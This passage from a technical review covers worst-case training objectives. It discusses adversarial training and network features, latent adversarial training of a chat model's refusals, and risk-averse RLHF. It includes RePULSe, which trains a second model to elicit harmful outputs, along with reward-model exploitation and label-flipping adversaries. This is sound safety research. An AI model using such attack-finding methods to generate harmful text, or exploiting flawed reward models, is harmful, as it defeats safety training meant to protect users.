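Nearly all of these results concern group DRO and fixed weights. Researchers have mostly reported accuracy for CVaR. Nguyen and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies from earlier work of 75.9 percent on Waterbirds, 64.4 percent on CelebA and 60.5 percent on CivilComments. Their own average-loss networks scored 69.8, 44.4 and 63.2 percent. CVaR seems to help on the two image datasets but not on CivilComments, and it helps less than group DRO on images. We can't tell from these figures whether the gains on images come from better features or a better final layer.

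For focal loss, existing comparisons cover the size of a network's weights and the geometry of its last layer, but not the features or circuits behind them. Last-layer retraining would be a quick first test for both focal loss and CVaR. CVaR may be the more interesting of the two. It doesn't use group labels and can emphasize mislabeled pictures as well as waterbirds on land, so the results for group DRO may not carry over.

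## Training against worst-case perturbations

The classifier studies in the last section changed how much each training picture counted. Adversarial training instead changes each picture slightly to raise its loss as much as possible. Studies of this method provide some of the best evidence that a worst-case objective can change the features a network learns. But because the method also changes the inputs, they provide only limited evidence about reweighting.

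### The worst version of every input

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give the standard formula. For $N$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and right answers $y_i$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta_i$ is the alteration (or perturbation) and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it. It computes how each pixel affects the loss, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and pulls the picture back if it has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. After several such steps, it updates the network on the result.

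This is the kind of DRO in which the examples themselves move. The uncertainty set includes every dataset we can make by moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label the same. Because each input can move independently, the worst dataset contains the worst version of every input, which gives the formula above.

Every example keeps its weight of $1/N$. The relative pull of the examples can still change, since some inputs are easier to attack than others and their losses rise more. But this doesn't have to happen. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the worst perturbation lowers every example's margin $m$ by the same amount, $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Under an exponential loss, the result is

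$$e^{-(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert)}=e^{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}\,e^{-m}.$$

All the losses grow by the same factor, so no example gains weight relative to another. Adversarial training in this case adds a penalty on $\lVert w\rVert$, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes in its input.

The theorems about interpolation don't apply to adversarial training either. A large network can fit every original picture and still have a high loss on slightly altered ones, so adversarial training can keep changing the network even when reweighting the original pictures would have no errors left to correct.

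### Robust and brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary classifiers are easy to attack because they use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. A faint texture that people don't notice might be one, while the shape of an ear would be a robust feature.

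To test this, they built a new training set from the representations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they took a different random picture, adjusted its pixels until its last-layer activations matched those of the first, and gave it the first picture's label. The new pictures should contain the features the robust network represents, while any others should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then trained new classifiers on both sets by minimizing average loss, with no perturbations. The table shows their accuracy on the original test pictures. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, changes each color value by less than 1 percent of its range.

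| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Average loss, pictures built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Average loss, pictures built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that adversarial training changed more than the final layer. The procedure matched activations before that layer, so the two new training sets would have been equivalent if the two networks had shared the same representation. Instead, training on one set produced considerable robustness, while training on the other produced almost none.

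The third row also shows how much the training data matter. A network trained on average loss, with no worst-case objective of its own, became fairly robust just because its training images contained different features. It was still less robust than a network given full adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether brittle patterns alone are enough to classify pictures. They perturbed each picture until an ordinary network put it in a different class, and then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabeled, with dogs labeled as cats, for example. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on this dataset got 63.3 percent of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they instead assigned all pictures from each class to the same wrong class, accuracy was 43.7 percent. A network that relied on the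 visible patterns in that second dataset would misclassify ordinary pictures, so the network must have learned from the brittle ones.

Brittle features may not explain every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use brittle features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Gradients and inverted representations

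Other early evidence came from Tsipras and colleagues, who computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss and plotted the results as images. For ordinary networks the plots looked like noise, whereas for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Tsipras and colleagues described these experiments as exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visualizations.

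A later study, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), measured this effect by comparing the gradients with independent estimates of the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of real images. As the networks became more robust, the similarity rose and then fell, so the most robust networks didn't have the most meaningful gradients.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust representations are approximately invertible, meaning that a picture can be roughly reconstructed from its activations. In the datasets that Ilyas and colleagues built, matching a picture's activations in the robust network produced something that resembled the picture, but matching them in the ordinary network mostly left the random starting picture as it was, with small changes that people can't interpret.

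*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) finds that robust representations are almost invertible, even for pictures unlike the training data. This is a little surprising, because a network that ignores brittle patterns might be expected to keep less information about its input. The paper also reports that robust representations transfer better to other tasks. Salman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

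Robust features can still be spurious, however. In CIFAR-10, the color green is a robust feature strongly correlated with frogs. A small perturbation can't turn a green picture brown, so adversarial training does little to reduce a network's reliance on the color. The water behind a waterbird is probably robust for the same reason.

### Superposition in robust networks

More recent work examines whether adversarial training changes how networks pack features together. Interference from superposition stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it large by choosing inputs that ordinary data never contain. If 20 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.3, raising each by only 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.3.

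*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in small networks that add up evidence for several classes. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, successful attacks closely followed the directions predicted from the interference, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though there may be other causes.

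If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training against those attacks should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found this effect in networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They trained the robust networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. At a given level of sparsity, the robust networks represented fewer features per neuron than the ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. They suggest, as an intuition they have not proven, that adversarial training minimizes the worst expected interference over a range of unusual data distributions. That objective would have the same form as distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

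Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were 30 times as large as the other 70. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels tested. Networks trained on ordinary inputs kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

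The learned features clearly changed, but the experiment's design made that likely. The attacks could change an input by about 10 percent of the average input length, and the large features account for nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, the perturbation was about five times the size of an active small feature, so the network could hardly have recovered the small features reliably. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The result shows what happens when perturbations overwhelm some features, but it doesn't establish how often that happens in practice.

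For larger networks, nobody knows the true features, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained them on activations from ResNet-18 networks with different levels of robustness to ImageNet attacks. The more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary mainly in a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

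Bereska and colleagues measured something closer to a feature count. They calculated each dictionary direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then the number of "effective features",

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Ten directions with equal shares give $F=10$, while one dominant direction and nine with very small shares give an $F$ close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

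On this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. The number of effective features up to doubled in two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 percent in ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and increased up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Bereska and colleagues attribute these differences to spare capacity, which lets a network add features that help it resist attacks. A network without spare capacity has to give up some of the features it has.

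The toy results fit this account, since a network with 20 neurons for 100 features is always short of capacity. But some measurements don't fit it neatly. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes added features when stronger training removed them. The counts also depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as literal numbers of features. The results do rule out a general rule that training against worst cases makes representations simpler.

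### Circuits in a robust language model

Changing a model's features doesn't necessarily simplify the circuits that use them. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Starting from the same pretrained weights, Elimadi trained one copy on ordinary text and six others on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed text. All seven trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. Words can't be altered by tiny amounts, so Elimadi perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

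In the main test, the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that occurs only once. The ordinary copy got 99.6 percent of these right and the most robust copy 99.4 percent, so a difference in their circuits can't come from one model being worse at the task.

Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by estimated importance and kept only the top ones intact. The other connections carried activations from a prompt with the two names swapped. The intact connections form the circuit, and its faithfulness is the fraction of the model's original preference for the right name that it restores. The table gives the number of connections needed for each level of faithfulness, measured on a coarse scale.

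| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy also used 26 percent fewer sparse-autoencoder features on this task. Its circuit was much smaller than the other model's at the 95 percent level, but the same size at 85 percent.

The large gap at 95 percent is fairly convincing. All six robust copies needed 2,000 connections, and when both models were trained on a second collection of text, the robust one needed 2,000 and the ordinary one 8,000. But the ordinary model was trained only once on each collection, and its two counts differed by a factor of two, so we don't have a good estimate of how much its count varies between reruns. The robust model's smaller circuit also doesn't necessarily implement a different algorithm. The ordinary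 model might use the same core procedure with many weak contributions from elsewhere. Testing this would require working out what the shared and unshared connections compute.

The comparison also lacks a control trained with random perturbations of the same size, so we can't tell whether the smaller circuit comes from training on worst-case perturbations or just from training on noisy embeddings.

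### Perturbing a chat model's hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation inside the network instead of at its input. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Perturbing hidden activations is meant to expose failures that no one has thought to write a prompt for, because the activations may represent more abstract properties than the input does.

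Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how this affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse such requests: the original, one fine-tuned with perturbations to its embeddings, and one fine-tuned with perturbations to its activations at layer 4 of 32.

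They then took 100 pairs of prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and subtracted the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's. A singular value decomposition of the 100 differences finds the direction that accounts for the most variance, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | All others |
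|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 44% | 5% | 51% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 26% |

Latent training mainly increased the second direction's share, which became about four times as large. The first direction's share rose by only about 5 percentage points over the original, no more than it fell after embedding-space training.

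The embedding-trained model is a control for the effects of further fine-tuning and of adversarial training in general. It was also fine-tuned against worst-case perturbations, using the same code, but its second direction stayed at 5 percent. This suggests that the latent-trained model's extra 15 points came from where the perturbations were applied. The control is imperfect because Abbas and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each method.

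The evidence is also limited to one model and 100 prompt pairs, with no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much these shares would vary between seeds. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so the second direction might have little to do with refusal. Abbas and colleagues don't say which layer the variance figures describe.

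Even if the result holds up, it describes only the geometry of a representation. A larger second direction could mean that the model represents something new about harmful requests, or the same information with different strengths. The change did seem to affect security. The latent-trained model resisted attacks derived from the original model better than the original did, but it was more vulnerable than the embedding-trained model to attacks derived from its own activations.

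### When reweighting would have the opposite effect

Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a simple classification task that shows why these studies don't imply that tail weighting should also favor robust features.

Each example in the task has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each made of independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.04 towards the label. Any one of them barely predicts the label, but their average keeps the 0.04 shift and has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label more than 99.9 percent of the time.

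A classifier trained on average loss therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 moves their average from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same attack barely affects the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove, for a standard type of linear classifier, that adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature instead, and that it is then right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

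If we applied group DRO to the original, unperturbed examples, we could put those where the strong feature predicts the label correctly in one group and those where it doesn't in another. A classifier that relies on the strong feature would get every example in the second group wrong. The weak features work equally well in both groups, so group DRO would favor them. The strong feature has the same role as the background in Waterbirds, which also predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time. Both methods minimize a worst-case loss, but adversarial training keeps the strong feature while group DRO discards it.

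These studies therefore show that worst-case training can change a network's features, and perhaps its circuits, when it also changes the inputs. They don't show whether reweighting alone could do the same, or in which direction the features would move. A direct test would train two networks on the same fixed set of perturbed inputs, one with average loss and the other with CVaR. None of these studies made that comparison.

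## Fine-tuning language models against their worst outputs

Developers can apply tail weighting to a language model during fine-tuning, without perturbing its inputs or activations. The model writes responses, another model scores them, and the developer bases the updates on the lowest-scoring ones. Several groups have done this with CVaR and related objectives, and their models do better on hard prompts or produce bad outputs less often. None of these groups examined what changed inside the models.

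### Risk-averse RLHF

The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, this last stage maximizes the average of

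$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it, training can produce degenerate text that the reward model overrates.

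Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average in this objective with CVaR. Low rewards are the bad ones here, so the objective to maximize is

$$J_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le q_\alpha\right],$$

where $R$ is a response's reward and $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value that separates the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of rewards from the rest. For a batch of $B$ responses sampled from the current model, the gradient is approximately

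$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q_\alpha}(R_i-q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Suppose ten responses have rewards of −3.0, −1.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Their average is 0.19, but with $\alpha=0.2$ the CVaR is the average of the lowest two, −2.25. The quantile is −1.5, so the lowest response has a weight of (−3.0 + 1.5)/(0.2 × 10) = −0.75, and the update makes it less likely. The second-lowest response is at the quantile, so its weight is zero. Some software interpolates between neighboring values, which puts the quantile at −0.7 and gives the two lowest responses weights of −1.15 and −0.4. Either way, the other eight responses contribute nothing to the gradient.

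In practice, Chaudhary and colleagues use a simpler procedure:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on positive or non-toxic text, and keep a frozen copy as the reference.
2. Sample a batch of prompts and let the current model write one response to each.
3. Score the responses with the reward model.
4. Keep only the responses with the lowest rewards.
5. Update the model on those responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, including the penalty for drifting from the reference.
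6. Repeat, gradually keeping a smaller share of each batch.

In the example, the update would use the two lowest-reward responses. PPO compares their rewards with a learned estimate of the expected reward and normalizes the results, so the better parts of a bad response can become more likely.

The share shrinks gradually because a model that trains only on its failures may never learn what a good response is. Every weight in the CVaR gradient is zero or negative, so each update makes some bad responses less likely without favoring any particular good one. Early in training, the model needs examples in which it responded acceptably to a hostile prompt, and those examples usually lie outside the tail.

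In the movie-review experiment, training lasted 194 rounds with 128 responses each. All 128 counted for the first 30 rounds, after which the number fell steadily to 52 (the worst 40 percent) by round 185. About 73 percent of responses counted over the whole run, so training was much less tail-weighted overall than at its final setting.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small (the 2019 model that Elimadi used to compare circuits) and GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021). Both are small and old by current standards, and neither is a chat model. The task was to continue movie reviews from IMDB, Wikipedia discussion comments from the Jigsaw dataset, or web text from RealToxicityPrompts in a positive or non-toxic way. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better. Chaudhary and colleagues tabulated this comparison over all prompts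 for only two of the four experiments.

| Model and task | Hardest prompts, standard RLHF | Hardest prompts, risk-averse RLHF | All prompts, standard RLHF | All prompts, risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDB | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, IMDB | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The GPT-2 results for the hardest prompts are averages over three training runs. On IMDB, the standard deviations were 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so the 0.72 gap between the two methods is fairly uncertain. The gaps on the other two datasets are several times the variation between runs. The GPT-J results and the averages over all prompts come from single runs.

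The "tail" in these tests consists of the most negative or toxic prompts, not the model's worst responses. A model could improve its average on those prompts and still occasionally write something terrible. Training similarly emphasizes hard prompts because it compares responses across prompts, so the lowest rewards in a batch will often come from the hardest prompts rather than from unlucky responses to ordinary ones.

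Risk-averse training also raised the average reward, which is a little odd because standard RLHF is supposed to maximize it. The risk-averse models may have scored higher because they drifted further from their starting point. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of good texts, was slightly higher in every reported comparison (47.4 against 44.3 for GPT-2 on IMDB, for example). Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive adjustments. A comparison at equal drift would show how much of the gain comes from the tail weighting. Some of the gain could also come from exploiting the classifiers' mistakes, since the same classifiers supplied the rewards in training and the scores in testing.

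### Failures that never appear in the sample

A response can enter the tail only if the model writes it during training. The movie-review run sampled about 25,000 responses. A failure that occurs once in a million responses has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing in such a run, but a released model that answers a billion queries would produce it about a thousand times. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it only discards more of the responses the model did write. Training also makes the remaining failures harder to find, because the model samples them less often.

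Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second language model to find the first one's failures. The second model learns to approximate the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ now controls how strongly the distribution favors low rewards. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of −7 and all the others have a reward of 3. With $\beta=1$, the bad response becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others, and makes up about 2 percent of the samples. The method, called RePULSe, uses these samples to lower the probability of bad responses directly. A standard RLHF update on the first model's own samples keeps the average reward high.

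In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues had a model complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it, with nearly the same average reward.

They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average reward and the frequency of very low-reward responses, especially where such responses were already rare. One comparison method used the same kind of loss but sampled from the model being trained, so the second model seems to help. RePULSe also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although that test used only ten prompts.

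RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the alternatives. When they weakened the drift penalty, which left the models with a lot still to learn, RePULSe did much worse than methods given the full number of updates. The search may also work less well on models that already behave well, because the second model can't learn much from failures that almost never occur. The second model is also trained to produce harmful text, so a highly capable one would be dangerous if misused.

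### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Another approach separates helpfulness from harm. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a constraint on the distribution of costs. Let $Q_\theta(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the model's responses don't exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the same for the starting model. The constraint is

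$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\}\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The function $w$ determines which parts of the distribution count. A constant $w$ counts them all equally, while the CVaR version counts only the costliest responses. The idea comes from stochastic dominance, which requires the new model to have a cost no higher than the old one at every quantile. The constraint is weaker than that, because it ignores any quantile at which the new model is worse.

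Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with several choices of $w$ and three random seeds for each. Their cost model classified 55 percent of the starting model's responses to a set of test prompts as safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, 92 percent for constant weights (with a standard deviation of 5 points), and 97 percent for the CVaR version. The constant and CVaR versions use the same algorithm and differ mainly in their weights, so comparing them is one of the cleaner tests of tail weighting in a language model, though the 5-point gain from CVaR is about one standard deviation.

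The CVaR version reduced the costs in the tail but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and the reward model scored its responses as less helpful. Some smoother weightings, which emphasize the tail without ignoring the rest, produced safe responses about 96 percent of the time with no clear loss of helpfulness. Another language model compared responses from the CVaR version and Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. It judged the CVaR version's response less harmful in 29 percent of cases and more harmful in 25 percent, and the rest were ties. That difference is well within the variation between seeds.

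### One model for many risk levels

Developers who use CVaR have to choose $\alpha$ before training, and there is no accepted way to do so. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so that users can change it later. They use another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta-G,0)\right]\right\},$$

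where $G$ is the reward minus the drift penalty. The best threshold $\eta$ is the quantile. If we treat the ten rewards in the earlier example as values of $G$ and set $\eta=-1.5$, the formula gives −1.5 − 5 × 0.15 = −2.25, as before. A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each $\alpha$. Responses below the threshold count in proportion to their shortfall, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Because the threshold depends on the prompt, an unusually bad response to an easy prompt can count too, which is less likely when the algorithm ranks a whole batch together.

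The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters. On a task that rewarded harmless responses, the conditioned model had a CVaR of 8.54 at $\alpha=0.2$, a level it hadn't trained on. Liu and colleagues also used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train models for single risk levels. A model trained at $\alpha=0.2$ scored 8.58, while one trained at $\alpha=0.9$ scored 5.57. Conditioning therefore lets one model handle different risk levels, but it didn't improve the tail over a model trained for the level being tested. The conditioned model took about 8 percent longer to train than a single fixed-risk model and had about 1 percent more parameters.

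On the same task, training at $\alpha=0.1$ gave better results than training at $\alpha=0.9$ even when Liu and colleagues averaged over the worst 80 percent of responses (9.14 against 8.74). Stronger risk aversion appears to have no drawback here, but the score measured only harmlessness, so it would not have fallen if the model had become less helpful.

### Wrong labels and mistaken rewards

Tail weighting also magnifies mistakes in the feedback. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses and wrongly gives ten good ones terrible scores. In an ordinary average, those ten carry 1 percent of the weight. CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ counts only the 20 lowest-scoring responses and gives each $1/\alpha=50$ times its usual weight, so the ten would carry half the total weight and training would push the model away from good answers. If the reward model instead gives a harmful response a high score,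 that response never enters the tail, and training does not correct it.

Methods that train directly on human preferences have the same weakness. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the response people preferred relative to the one they rejected. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies DRO to this loss, so mislabeled pairs can get extra weight. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among this approach's limitations.

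Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, calculate how much the damage can grow. They consider a learner that receives one comparison in each of $K$ rounds, while an adversary flips up to $C$ of the labels. Leaving out smaller terms and factors unrelated to $\alpha$, $K$ and $C$, their upper bound on the learner's total loss in CVaR, compared with the best possible policy, grows in proportion to

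$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the first term, which comes from ordinary uncertainty, becomes 10 times as large, and the term for flipped labels 100 times.

One remedy for false labels is to give less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still very uncertain, since a false label does the most damage there. The algorithm sets each weight before it sees the label, so an adversary can't change the weight by flipping that label. In simulations with 20 flipped labels and $\alpha=0.2$, this roughly halved the total loss compared with a method that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes did even better, but its uncertainty estimates became unreliable when there were many flips. The simulated problem had only nine possible actions and four outcomes, so the results may not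 carry over to language models.

If labels flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$, developers can also correct the DPO loss itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as given})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With 10 percent of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss with the label reversed. The errors cancel only on average over many pairs, so the correction may not work with an objective that singles out the pairs with the highest losses. It also doesn't cover systematic mistakes. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the preference as uncertain. For each pair, it uses the worst case within a limited range around the estimated probability that people prefer one response to the other.

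### Behavior and internal mechanisms

The four papers that fine-tuned language models against their worst outputs measured rewards, costs, text quality and resistance to attack, but not activations, features or circuits. They show that tail weighting can improve a model's behavior on hard prompts and rare failures, but not whether it changes the model's circuits. The drift penalty doesn't show this either, because it limits changes in the output probabilities, not in the computation that produces them.

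The nearest thing to evidence about mechanisms is a comparison of two ways Liu and colleagues supplied $\alpha$ to their model. In one version, $\alpha$ changed only the final linear layer, which converts the last representation into scores for the next token. In the other, it changed some of the attention parameters, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The attention version did only slightly better. A small model can therefore adjust its risk aversion almost entirely through its final layer, much as a new final layer was enough to match group DRO in most of the classifier experiments. But the comparison covers only differences between risk levels within one fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may also have changed the layers that all the risk levels share, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare those layers with the original model's.

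## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Researchers know more about how ordinary fine-tuning changes a language model's internals than about how tail-weighted fine-tuning does. Their findings fit two views. One is that fine-tuning mostly reuses the model's existing circuits and slightly adjusts how strongly the model uses them. The other is that the training objective influences which circuit carries the behavior, so two models that refuse the same requests may do so through different mechanisms. Tail-weighted training probably won't create new circuits if the first view is right, but it might if the second is.

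### Activation patching

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching, a general form of the copying test described earlier for the bird networks. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. All of them add their outputs to a shared running total called the residual stream. Patching shows which of these components a behavior depends on. To study refusal, for example, a researcher can:

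1. Give the model a harmful request and record its refusal score, which is how strongly it favors beginning its reply with a refusal over beginning it with a compliant answer.
2. Give it a harmless request, record the score again, and save the activations of every component.
3. Run the harmful request a second time, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the harmless request.
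4. Record the new score and calculate

$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{harmful}}}{s_{\text{harmless}}-s_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

Suppose the score is 4 for the harmful request, −2 for the harmless one, and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so replacing that one component moved the model halfway from refusing to complying. An effect of zero means replacing the component didn't change the score. A negative effect means the model favored refusal even more after the replacement, so the component normally works against refusal.

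Patching can miss two components that can each do the same job alone, because replacing either one has little effect even though the model needs at least one of them. When patching does locate a component, it doesn't show what that component computes.

### Small weight changes that separate unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied three ways of teaching a model to refuse: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, and unlearning, which also makes the harmful answer less likely. They trained a small language model on an artificial language so that they knew exactly which inputs were unsafe. Each input combined a task with an object, and whether it was safe depended on both. In English, for example, designing a bomb would be unsafe, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs would be safe. The model first learned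 to perform all the tasks, and then learned during safety fine-tuning to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations.

After safety fine-tuning, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe cluster also became much narrower, with a single direction accounting for about 62 percent of its variance, compared with 12 percent for the safe cluster.

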